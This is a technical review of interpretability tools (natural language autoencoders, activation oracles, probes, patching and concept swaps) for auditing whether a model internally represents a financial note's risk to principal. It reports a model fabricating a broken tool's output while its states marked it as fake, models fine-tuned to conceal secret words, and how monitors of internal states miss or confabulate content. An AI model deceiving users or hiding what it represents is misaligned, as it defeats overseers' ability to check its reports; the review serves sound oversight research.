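Inventions like the Swiss bank are common and are called *confabulation*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split the descriptions of Opus 4.6's states into separate claims and check them against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Many false claims were still related to the text's subject. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention.

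*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge, who saw only the description, answered questions about the text and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge checked each claim in the description against the text.

| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
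|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

So a description can be very informative even though at least three-quarters of its claims have no basis in the text. Such a claim isn't necessarily false, because a state could represent something the prompt never states, such as a risk to principal, and a judge might mark that claim as unsupported. But this doesn't explain many of the errors. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description had "Kristopher Ellis" and "Scott Gellell".

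The training objective allows this because it rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Suppose a verbalizer writes "protected" for every unprotected note and "unprotected" for every protected one, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. The reconstructions are as good as before, but a human reader gets every note wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent relabelling. Such private meanings don't seem to be the main problem in practice. On Qwen's descriptions, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer did no worse than the one that had, though for Gemma the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer did have some advantage.

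A more ordinary explanation is that a few true phrases account for most of the FVE. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the first stage of training. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The false summaries usually still quoted the last token correctly, and an NLA whose summaries covered only the end of the text reached 0.67 with less training. An FVE of 0.7 is therefore almost no evidence that a sentence about principal in the middle of a description is true.

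True information can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely states that point up, down, left and right. A description that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, which average to zero, so the reconstructor can't guess any better than with no description.

More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed about level. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing got better results by adding a short final phase in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive.

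These descriptions carry some information about how things relate. A list of words would lose that information, because "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words. Lek and colleagues gave a judge either the description of the right text or that of a closely related text with a different answer, and compared the probability it assigned to the correct answer. After the first stage of training, the right description multiplied that probability by about 2 to 3 on average, and after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, by between 3 and 11. Their tests covered topics and grammar as well as relations, so the figures don't show how well an NLA would separate "the principal depends on the index" from "the interest depends on the index".

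### Deciding which sentences to trust

The simplest way to judge a claim from the verbalizer is to check whether it recurs across tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. This check should work well against random inventions. If the Swiss bank becomes a French one at the next token, neither claim deserves much trust. The check works less well against systematic mistakes. A verbalizer that associates share indexes with losses may write "the investor may lose principal" at every position after "linked to a share index", regardless of what the studied model has computed.

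The reconstructor provides a second check. Deleting true claims from a description increased the error more than deleting false ones on average, though individual results were noisy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a more precise version that reverses one claim and leaves the rest unchanged. For the note, the auditor would change "can lose principal" to "cannot lose principal" and compare the two reconstructions. The claim is *grounded* in the state if the error grows, although a grounded claim can still be false. If the error doesn't grow, the reconstructor wasn't using that claim.

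Even a grounded, true claim may misdescribe what the state does. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), an explanation is faithful when the role it gives a state is the role the state plays in producing the output. Testing this requires an intervention, which NLAs can be used to build. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Opus 4.6's state at the end of a line of verse, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted the related words, then reconstructed a state from each version. When they added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's real state, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time.

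In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit did not mention any number. Both results show that the reconstructor's vectors affect the model roughly as the descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence that the original state contained the original claim, because steering the model toward "mouse" might work even if it had never planned "rabbit".

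### The text-inference objection

The main objection to verbalizers is that they may reconstruct the surrounding text from the state and then reason from it. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last state almost always determines the whole prompt. A verbalizer could recover "linked to a share index" and "falls by half", infer that the investor may lose principal, and report that as a description of the state. The studied model might never have drawn that conclusion.

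The usual training encourages this. Oracles are trained to write the text around a state, and NLAs start from summaries of that text. Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a very similar method, reports in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* that the outputs are usually guesses about the context rather than good descriptions of the state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls the problem *text inversion* and attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to it.

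*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested the objection by carrying out the two steps separately. One model reconstructed the input text from the states, and another answered the questions from that text. When given states from every position in a layer, this method could match the verbalizer's accuracy. A good score on those benchmarks therefore can't show that verbalizers do anything more, though the result doesn't prove that they work this way.

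A verbalizer's answer can also come from what it learned in training rather than from the state it receives. An oracle fine-tuned from Qwen retains most of what Qwen learned, including facts that Qwen's developers trained it not to discuss. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that the oracle answered questions about such facts more readily when it received no states. An oracle will likewise have learned that structured notes can lose principal, so the simplest control for the note is to ask the question with the placeholder empty, or filled with a state from an unrelated text, and see whether the answer changes.

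Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer might infer more than the state encodes. They suggest that an NLA should be less prone to this than a model answering a follow-up question, because it receives one state rather than the whole conversation. That may hold for conclusions that need many scattered clues. But "may lose principal" follows so closely from "linked to a share index" that one state could easily give the verbalizer enough to infer it.

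Sometimes an auditor wants to recover the text. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer to list the instructions a model is following, using only states from the model's reply. Its reward is the fraction of the real instructions it lists, minus 0.4 times the fraction of its list that has no support, minus a penalty for lists that are far too long or short. Suppose a bank uses the system prompt to tell its assistant to recommend the note, mention the 9%, be brief and avoid the subject of losses. A list with three of these instructions and one invented instruction scores 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65. In the paper's tests, PRISM averaged 0.754, compared with 0.532 for the best other method. Finding "avoid the subject of losses" would help an auditor, even though PRISM had in effect recovered part of the prompt. But recovering the prompt wouldn't show what the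 model had concluded about the note.

### Same text, different states

The clearest answer to the objection comes from holding the text fixed and changing the state. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned four open models separately to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow", producing twelve taboo models, then applied Anthropic's released verbalizers, which had been trained only on the original models. Over whole conversations, the descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

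A hint such as "it lights up the night" could reveal the word, so the important comparison uses only positions in the user's message and the chat layout, which were identical for the three versions of each model and contained none of the words. At those positions, the verbalizer named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's general knowledge can explain that difference, so the word must have come from the state.

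In the same figures, most of the verbalizer's descriptions left out the one word that these models had been trained specifically to keep active. A model's passing inference about a note could well appear less often, so an auditor learns very little from one description that doesn't mention loss.

Single words are also easier to recover than facts. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only the sentence "My name is" and a name. The oracle had to name that person's country, sport or favorite food. It had never seen the biographies, so it couldn't get the answer from the prompt or its own knowledge. It was right about 14% of the time on the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models were right over 80% of the time, although they did little better than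 chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

Researchers could combine the two designs to test for loss of principal. They would invent a product, say the Alder Note, and fine-tune one copy of a model on documents in which a fall in the index reduces the principal, and a second copy on matching documents in which the principal is protected. Both copies would then read the same prompt, which gives only the product's name. If the verbalizer's descriptions mention a possible loss of principal for the first copy but not the second, the claim came from the state. This would show that a verbalizer can read a fact about a note that the model learned in fine-tuning. It wouldn't show the same for the running prompt, where the model has to work out the risk from the stated terms.

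### Comparing with a reader who sees only the text

Another test measured whether a description gives an auditor any information that the conversation doesn't. Denamganaï took 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B, wrote a short true account of each, and changed one or two claims to make false versions. A language model then ranked the accounts using either the NLA's description or the conversation. On a scale where shuffled evidence scores 0% and a perfect ranking scores 100%, the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the conversation scored 92% to 100%. When an activation oracle's answers replaced the descriptions, they scored 19%, and the logit lens scored at most 7%.

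Descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation a state came from. This is consistent with the split between themes and details, and it is a problem for the note, because "can lose principal" and "cannot lose principal" differ by only one claim.

In this comparison, the conversation already settles which account is true, so no description of a state can do better. Descriptions should be more useful for questions about the model's own processing. Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, using a second run without the hint to establish the truth. A probe could detect from the state whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared predictors that forecast how changes to the prompt would affect the model. One saw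 only the conversation, while the others could also use an oracle, an NLA or other tools. Bazzani and Mossing report that the tools did not improve the forecasts.

Their own results are more favorable. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blog author's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read a few descriptions of its own states than when it read the text. Its states evidently contained information that it couldn't report when asked directly. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was far more accurate than Qwen was with either the text or the descriptions. The descriptions therefore revealed something about Qwen, but an auditor who only wanted to know the writer's native language should have given the text to a better model. Similarly, any strong model can determine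 from the note whether its terms put principal at risk, so a description is useful only if it shows whether the audited model represented that risk.

Bazzani and Mossing also built office tasks with a broken tool, and Qwen sometimes made up the tool's result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that Qwen represented the result as fake while presenting it as real. This is close to the denial case for the note, where a reply promises full repayment and the state represents a possible loss. The researchers didn't use the test to compare versions of the method because the scores varied too much between training runs.

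### Blind spots from fine-tuning

An auditor who wants to read a bank's customized model might think of training an oracle on that model's own states. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make things worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words, then trained oracles on the resulting states and on those of the original model. For models that had trained only on the taboo game and still gave hints, the oracles named the secret word this often:

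| Oracle trained on states from | Exact word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model concealing a different word | 71% |
| A model concealing the same word | 35% |

(The 94% is far above the 21% in Karvonen and colleagues' test, probably because their models had trained mostly on ordinary chat and carried a weaker trace of the word.) With models that refused to give hints, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

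The secret word still reached the oracle with the blind spot, since probes could detect it in the oracle's layers. It was lost in the middle-to-late layers, where the oracle turns its input into an answer. A likely reason is that the word was present in every state the oracle trained on but was hardly ever the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

Fine-tuning an assistant to sell investments could have the same effect on its oracle. If nearly every state the assistant produces contains some trace of "risk to principal", an oracle trained on those states may learn to omit that risk from its descriptions while still describing other subjects well. An auditor would do better to start with a verbalizer trained on the original model, and to test it on a copy with a known claim about principal deliberately trained into it.

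## Why a represented claim may not reach the output

A lens, a probe or a verbalizer might find the claim "this note can lose principal" in a state whose top-ranked next token is "receive", but none of these tools shows why the output leaves out the claim. The model may state it a few words later, which is harmless. A late layer may have cancelled it, or training may have taught the model to write about something else. These explanations can all fit the same reading, so researchers distinguish them by changing the state and checking how the reply changes.

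### Patching and ablation

*Activation patching* copies a state from one run of a model into another. It works best with matched prompts, like those for training a probe. Take "The principal depends on the index and the interest does not" (unprotected) and the same sentence with "principal" and "interest" exchanged (protected), each followed by "If the index falls by half, the investor will". Suppose the model ranks "receive" first after both, then goes on to "receive only half" for the unprotected note and "receive full repayment" for the protected one. The patch takes four steps:

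1. Run the protected prompt and save the state at "will" after some middle layer.
2. Run the unprotected prompt to the same layer and position, and overwrite the state there with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and have the model write its whole reply.
4. Repeat with a state saved from a different unprotected note, as a control.

If overwriting the state with the protected one changes the reply to "receive full repayment", but overwriting it with the control leaves the reply at "only half", then something that differs between the two kinds of note caused the change, not the overwriting itself.

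Suppose the patch in the toy model changes only *exposure*, from 6 to 0. The probabilities for the next token stay the same, but one token later the probability of "only" falls from 0.73 to 0.12. Someone who compared only the next tokens would conclude that the patch had no effect.

In a real model, the patch could fail even if the state matters, because the words that describe the terms are still in the prompt, and later positions can attend to them and recompute the risk. The usual remedy is to patch those positions too. A whole state also encodes more than the claim, including which noun came last, so the control note should use different wording.

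*Ablation* removes something instead of replacing it with a counterpart. To ablate a direction, given as a vector $u$ of length 1, one subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

Researchers can also ablate a whole attention head by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. In the toy model, ablating exposure has the same effect as the patch because protected notes happen to have an exposure of 0. If their exposure were −6, ablation would leave the state halfway between the two kinds of note, at a value neither produces.

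### Five causes

Oliver's Notes lists four reasons why a model may encode something that its output doesn't show: a later component suppresses it, it never reaches the directions that determine the output, its probability is spread over several wordings, or instruction tuning diverts the reply. A fifth reason is that the model holds the claim for a later token. Oliver's Notes gives no data for its list, and the evidence is stronger for some causes than for others.

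Grammar alone can delay a claim, as it delays the amount after "the investor will". If this is the cause, the patch should change later words but not the next token, and blocking attention from later positions to the patched one should remove the effect. Anthropic's researchers found a clear case of delayed expression in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model finished the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens listed "fight" before the model had written the first word of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the model's internal state, the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending was affecting the words that led up to it. Similarly, a represented loss might influence the next token without being expressed in it. It could make "receive" more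 likely than "keep", since "receive" can lead to "only half".

The same paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also identifies some of the attention heads that carry such content forward. The researchers added a concept such as "lightning" to the model's internal states on the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model didn't name the concept until the point in its reply where the question called for it. When the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that best copy J-lens directions from one position to another, the rate of naming the concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it. On ordinary text, switching off the copying heads changed the top-ranked token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so someone checking only next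 tokens would have missed most of what these heads do.

A later layer can suppress a token by lowering its logit. Suppose the middle layers give "lose" a logit of 5, "receive" 4 and "still" 2, and a late attention head then subtracts 2 from "lose". The probability of "lose" drops from 0.71 to 0.24, and "receive" becomes the top token. Some heads, called copy-suppression heads, lower the score of a token that has already appeared in the text. If a user asks "Could I lose money?", "lose" may therefore become less likely in the answer. Ablating the head that subtracts 2 should return "lose" to 0.71. The auditor should repeat the ablation on a protected note. If the head lowers "lose" by the same amount there, it is suppressing the word regardless of the note's terms.

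Ablating the claim itself is a poor test for suppression. In one task, Anthropic's researchers found that Sonnet 4.5 needed a concept's J-lens direction in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but not to name it, which depended on the later layers. If the same holds for the note, removing "loss" from the earlier layers could disable the avoidance and make the model mention the loss.

A claim may also never move into directions that the unembedding reads. For example, a probe may find exposure at a middle layer, but no later layer converts it into a preference for some word, at this position or a later one. Testing this requires a second run in which the model states the risk, perhaps because the user asked about it directly. Copying the middle-layer state from that run into the original run shouldn't make the model state the risk, since the original run already has the claim in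 that form. Copying the state from a later layer should, because by then the second run has converted the claim into a form that affects the output.

The claim may also be likely overall but have its probability split among several wordings, none of which ranks first. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.30 for "still" (as in "still earn 9%"), 0.20 for "lose", 0.15 for "get", 0.12 for "recover", 0.10 for "suffer" and 0.03 for "forfeit", with the rest on other words. If the last five all lead to a statement of the loss, the model would warn the investor in 60% of sampled replies, yet greedy decoding would always begin with "still". Confirming this requires sampling whole replies with and without the protected state, sorting them by meaning and comparing the totals. Comparing only first words isn't enough, since "get" could also begin "get everything back". Neither is changing the state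 along the direction for "lose", because that may not affect "forfeit".

Intervening on a concept is also harder when the concept is longer than one token. Anthropic's researchers built directions for whole names from passages in which each name was the natural next word. Swapping the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. An auditor would likewise need a direction built for the whole phrase "loss of principal".

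The last cause is training, as when a bank uses reinforcement learning to reward its assistant for short, positive replies. When asked whether the note suits a cautious saver, the assistant might then discuss the 9% and leave out the loss, even though its states still represent it. The obvious test is to compare the tuned model with its base model. If both represent the loss but only the base model mentions it, the next step is to copy late-layer states between them and see whether the warning comes back. This assumes that training left the two models' coordinates roughly aligned, which someone would have to check first.

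Training can also create the unspoken content. Anthropic's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals such as animal welfare and cheap food, then forced its reply to begin with the option it had rejected. Right after the forced choice, "BUT" ranked high in the J-lens list, far higher than in the base model. The model still argued for the forced option in 88% of cases and backtracked only once, to say that it had no preferences. When the forced opening was a factual error instead, the model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case. So finding an unspoken objection in a tuned model doesn't show that the base model would have expressed it. The experiment also doesn't show that the "BUT" affected anything, since the researchers only read the model's internal states.

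### A test on grammar

The most detailed measurements of a gap between what a model encodes and what it answers come from syntax. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one leaving. In "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Choosing the nearest name gives the right answer for "told" and the wrong one for "promised". Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, gave 48 sentences of these two kinds, in English, Chinese and German, to seven models and measured the same two-way choice in three ways:

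- In the model's answers, they checked whether it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, averaging over a direct question and a choice between two paraphrases.
- With the logit lens, they checked which name scored higher at the best layer.
- With a linear probe, they tested each sentence after training on the others, again using the best layer.

| Model | Answers correct | Logit lens correct | Probe correct |
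|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 59% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct | 51% | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 79% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 57% | 69% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 51% | 58% | 63% |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| Gemma-4 E4B instruct | 47% | 58% | 67% |

The probe was always at least as accurate as the models' answers, and its lead averaged 21 percentage points. The gap was largest on "promised" sentences, where the small instruction-tuned Qwen answered 25% of the direct questions correctly and the probe got 90%. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 96% on paraphrases of "told" sentences but only 58% on paraphrases of "promised" sentences, while the probe scored 100% on both. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who is leaving but default to the nearest name when they answer.

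Some of the ordering comes from the scoring, which uses the best layer for the lens and for the probe but averages two formats for the answers. A more serious problem is that a probe can learn that the verb "promised" goes with the first name, even if the model hasn't determined who leaves. To check, the researchers trained the probe without any sentences containing a given verb, then tested it on those sentences. On "promised" sentences, only the probe for the 14-billion-parameter model still worked, with about 94% correct in the standard setup. The probes for the six smaller models depended heavily on having seen the verb, so the 65-point gap on the small Qwen may largely reflect what its probe had learned about verbs.

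The probe result is convincing for the larger model, but the gap between what that model represents and what it outputs depends on how one tests it. When the researchers averaged over both orders of the answer options, the model got 94% to 96% of the "promised" sentences right, about as many as the probe did on unseen verbs. Another way of scoring its answers gave only 50%. The model therefore represents who is leaving and uses this information in some formats but not others, which is a narrower result than a general failure to express what it encodes. For the note, this is a reason to ask about the risk in several ways before concluding that the model doesn't express it.

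Lu and colleagues then used patching to find the layer at which the information begins to affect the answer. They took the states at the two names and the final verb from one sentence, copied them into another of the same kind and language, and counted how often a wrong answer became right. From this they subtracted the rate for donor sentences that the model had itself got wrong, to cancel out the effect of merely disturbing the states. These are the results for direct questions about "promised" sentences:

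| Model | Layer where the probe reads best | Layer where patching works best | Net answers corrected there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 7 | 9 | 24 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 18 | 18 to 20 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct | 16 | 26 | 37 points |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 17 | 27 | 19 points |

In the base models, patching worked at or near the layer where the probe reads the answer, but in the tuned models it worked best ten layers later. The researchers infer that after instruction tuning, the information doesn't take a form the output can use until later layers, leaving layers in between where a probe can recover it but it doesn't yet help the answer.

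The ten-layer figure is less certain than it looks in the table, because it rests on two tuned models, only one of which has its own base model in the comparison. For "promised" sentences alone, the best probe in the small tuned Qwen is at layer 19, which would make the delay seven layers. In the larger model, patching worked almost as well from layer 22 onwards. At layer 27, the same kind of patch also made that model worse on "told" sentences, by 42 points relative to the control.

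Tuning also did not generally widen the gap in accuracy between the answers and the probe. The gap shrank in all four Qwen and Llama pairs that the researchers compared and grew only in the Gemma pair. On Llama-3.2-3B it shrank from 25 points to 4, entirely because the probe got worse. On the small Qwen, the answers lost 14% of their accuracy and the probe lost 11%, but on Llama-3.2-1B the answers lost 11% and the probe lost 23%.

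These results apply only partly to the note. To tell whether the principal or the interest depends on the index, a model must also work out which noun plays which role, and it could take a similar shortcut. The study therefore makes it plausible that a model represents the right assignment but answers with the wrong one. But the study's sentences contain everything needed to work out who leaves, so it doesn't test recalled facts, such as how a particular bank's notes work. It also doesn't test long replies or conclusions that need several steps. A delay of several layers in processing grammar also isn't evidence that tuning would make a model withhold a warning about losses, because nobody rewards a model for hiding who promised what.

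### Swapping and suppressing concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's experiments cover a much larger model and claims about facts. Their main tool exchanges two concepts in a state and leaves everything else alone. Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens directions for, say, "soccer" and "rugby". The coordinates $c = V^{\dagger}h$ measure how much of each the state $h$ contains, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which handles directions that aren't perpendicular. If $\sigma(c)$ is the same pair of numbers in reverse order, the new state is

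$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

A state with 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby" comes out with 0.5 and 3.

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens listed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the model's representation of "Soccer" for that of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps moved the replacement into the top five answers 88% of the time, counting only replacements that weren't already among the ten most likely answers.

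The researchers then tested whether the J-lens directions matter more than the rest of the state. They obtained a vector for each concept by another method, using the states just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that concept. A combination of 16 J-lens directions accounted for 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping this part moved the replacement concept into the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. When the researchers also held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values, the 5% fell to zero. Most of what a state contains about a concept can therefore have almost no effect on whether the model names it, and a probe trained on "loss" could be detecting that part.

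Swaps also change reasoning that the model doesn't write out. On 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate fact, like the spider in the question about legs, swapping the intermediate for another produced the matching new answer 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping intermediates took effect earlier than swapping the answers themselves, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has "8", which addresses the concern that the direction for "spider" might contain a little of the answer. On a larger set of 90 questions, the researchers again split independently obtained vectors in two. The J-lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials. The rest changed it in 28%, but only 6% when the researchers held the J-lens coordinates fixed.

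A model can use a single concept to answer several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" in the model's internal state made it give China's capital, language and continent. But across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping concepts produced the matching answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The swaps failed mostly where the original concept was already weak in the J-lens, as with small numbers. The model may represent small numbers elsewhere in its states, or in a form that the number tokens don't match.

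To suppress J-lens content in general, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a band of layers. They kept the directions for words already among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the model's next word. With the widest band, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that depend on an unstated intermediate result. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage. On summaries, translations and factual recall in the model's own words, it dropped below the level of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. A narrower ablation also made the model's reports of experience more mechanical, though still fluent,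 whether it was describing itself or another person.

A represented claim may have no effect on a task if the model relies on a different representation for that task, as one of these experiments suggests. The model was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal states. It then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all these tasks. Since the model used the passage's language to continue it, it must have relied on some other representation for that.

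A reading of "loss" could behave the same way. Replacing it with "gain" might reverse the model's answer to "Can this note lose principal?" but leave the next sentence of a brochure unchanged. Both results could be correct, and an auditor who ran only one test would reach the wrong general conclusion.

### Where a concept is visible and where changing it works

The place with the strongest reading may not be the best place to intervene. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, tested this for toxic language with OmniLens, which is similar to the tuned lens but needs less compute. It works at six kinds of place in each layer, including the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. For each kind, they measured how much toxic vocabulary the lens found and how far the model's toxicity fell when they subtracted a toxicity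 direction there.

On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.43, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The outputs of the feed-forward blocks showed the least toxicity, but changing them reduced the model's toxicity the most, by 34%. The inputs to these blocks showed a lot of toxicity, but changing them made the model more toxic. Toxic words may be easy to detect in the input because it contains everything earlier layers have written. Changing the input may work poorly because it alters what the block computes in ways that are hard to predict, whereas a change to the output goes directly into the residual stream.

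The correlation is weak evidence because, with only six kinds of place to rank, random orderings would give a value at least this negative about one time in five. The result does show that visibility can be a poor guide to where to intervene, and the best place varied between models. On GPT-2, changing the inputs to the attention blocks removed 2.2 times as much toxicity as the older method of changing selected attention heads, but on the 8-billion-parameter model it had almost no effect. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, switching off the heads with the strongest toxic readings was no better than switching off random ones, possibly because the signal was spread over many more heads. If "loss" is easiest to read at one layer of an assistant, a test of whether the assistant uses it should still cover other layers and components.

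### What a successful or failed intervention establishes

If patching in the protected state changes "receive only half" to "receive full repayment" and patching in the control state doesn't, the reply to this prompt depends on something that differs between the two states. If the notes are well matched, that difference is probably the claim about principal. The result doesn't show that the model believes the claim, or that it would use the same state for a differently worded question. Patching the claim out of a run that would have stated the loss is evidence that the original state contained it, but patching "loss" into an unrelated run isn't.

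A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In the grammar experiments, Lu and colleagues pushed the small tuned Qwen's states along the direction their probe had found, but no answer changed at any strength. Patching a later layer then corrected many answers of the same kind, so the first result alone didn't show that the model lacked usable information about who leaves. An intervention can also fail because a second copy of the claim survives at another position, because the concept lies mostly outside the changed direction, or because the task doesn't use the concept. For a failure to count as evidence, an auditor needs a case where the same intervention succeeds. If patching in the protected state reverses the answer to "Can this note lose principal?" but leaves a recommendation of the note unchanged, the patch works, and the recommendation probably doesn't depend on that state.

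Strong interventions can also change the output simply by damaging the model's computation. When Lu and colleagues pushed the states by at least three times their standard step, the model began to favor the same answer option regardless of the sentence. Pettyjohn and colleagues measured such damage in a different experiment. They added a vector representing the missing fact to help a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answer two-step questions. At four times the natural strength, this raised the average probability of the right answer from 1.3% to as much as 8.3%, depending on the layer. But it also changed the top-ranked token in 83% of examples even at a well-chosen layer, and in 95% at the last layer. Since the right answer remained improbable on average, few of those changes can have been to the right answer.

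Patching uses states the model produced itself, so it tends to disrupt the model less, but it can still create a combination that no text would produce, such as a protected state at "will" after a description of an unprotected note. The standard checks are to make a random change of the same size, measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and read the replies in full. If ablating "loss" removes the warning about principal but also leaves the model unable to recall the 9% interest and the index, the missing warning isn't evidence about the claim.

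## What has been found about financial risk inside models

Several studies have read or changed the internal states of models that handle financial questions. Their findings concern three things a state can represent. The first is a *topic*, such as investment risk, which comes up whether or not a note's principal is protected. The second is a *disposition*, a tendency in the model's own choices, such as preferring safe assets. The third is a *claim about a particular product*, such as "this note can lose principal", whose truth depends on the product's terms. A model can have a cautious disposition and still be wrong about the note, or represent the terms correctly and still recommend it. Most of the published evidence concerns topics and dispositions.

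### Topics

The most detailed map of financial topics comes from Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that He and colleagues applied to the unembedding matrix, but this one works on the model's states. A state is hard to read number by number because each of its few thousand numbers contributes to many concepts. The autoencoder rewrites the state as a much longer list that is almost all zeros, in the hope that each remaining number stands for one concept. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the two steps:

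$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = g(W_d z + b_d).$$

Here $h$ is the state, $z$ is the long list, and $\hat h$ is an approximation of the state rebuilt from the list. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping all but a few entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and its column in $W_d$ is the direction the feature adds to the state. In the toy model, a state with a loss of 3 and an exposure of 6 would ideally produce a list with 3 in one entry and 6 in another. Someone has to work out what each feature responds to, because training doesn't name them.

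Chen and colleagues used an autoencoder with 131,072 features that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned model. They chose 46 economic topics, such as leverage, derivatives and risk aversion, and had a language model write texts about each. They assigned each feature to the topic whose texts activated it most strongly and selectively, which left 7,278 relevant features. As a check, they asked Gemma for any three financial concepts while boosting the features of one topic. Boosting the derivatives features produced words such as "option" and "straddle".

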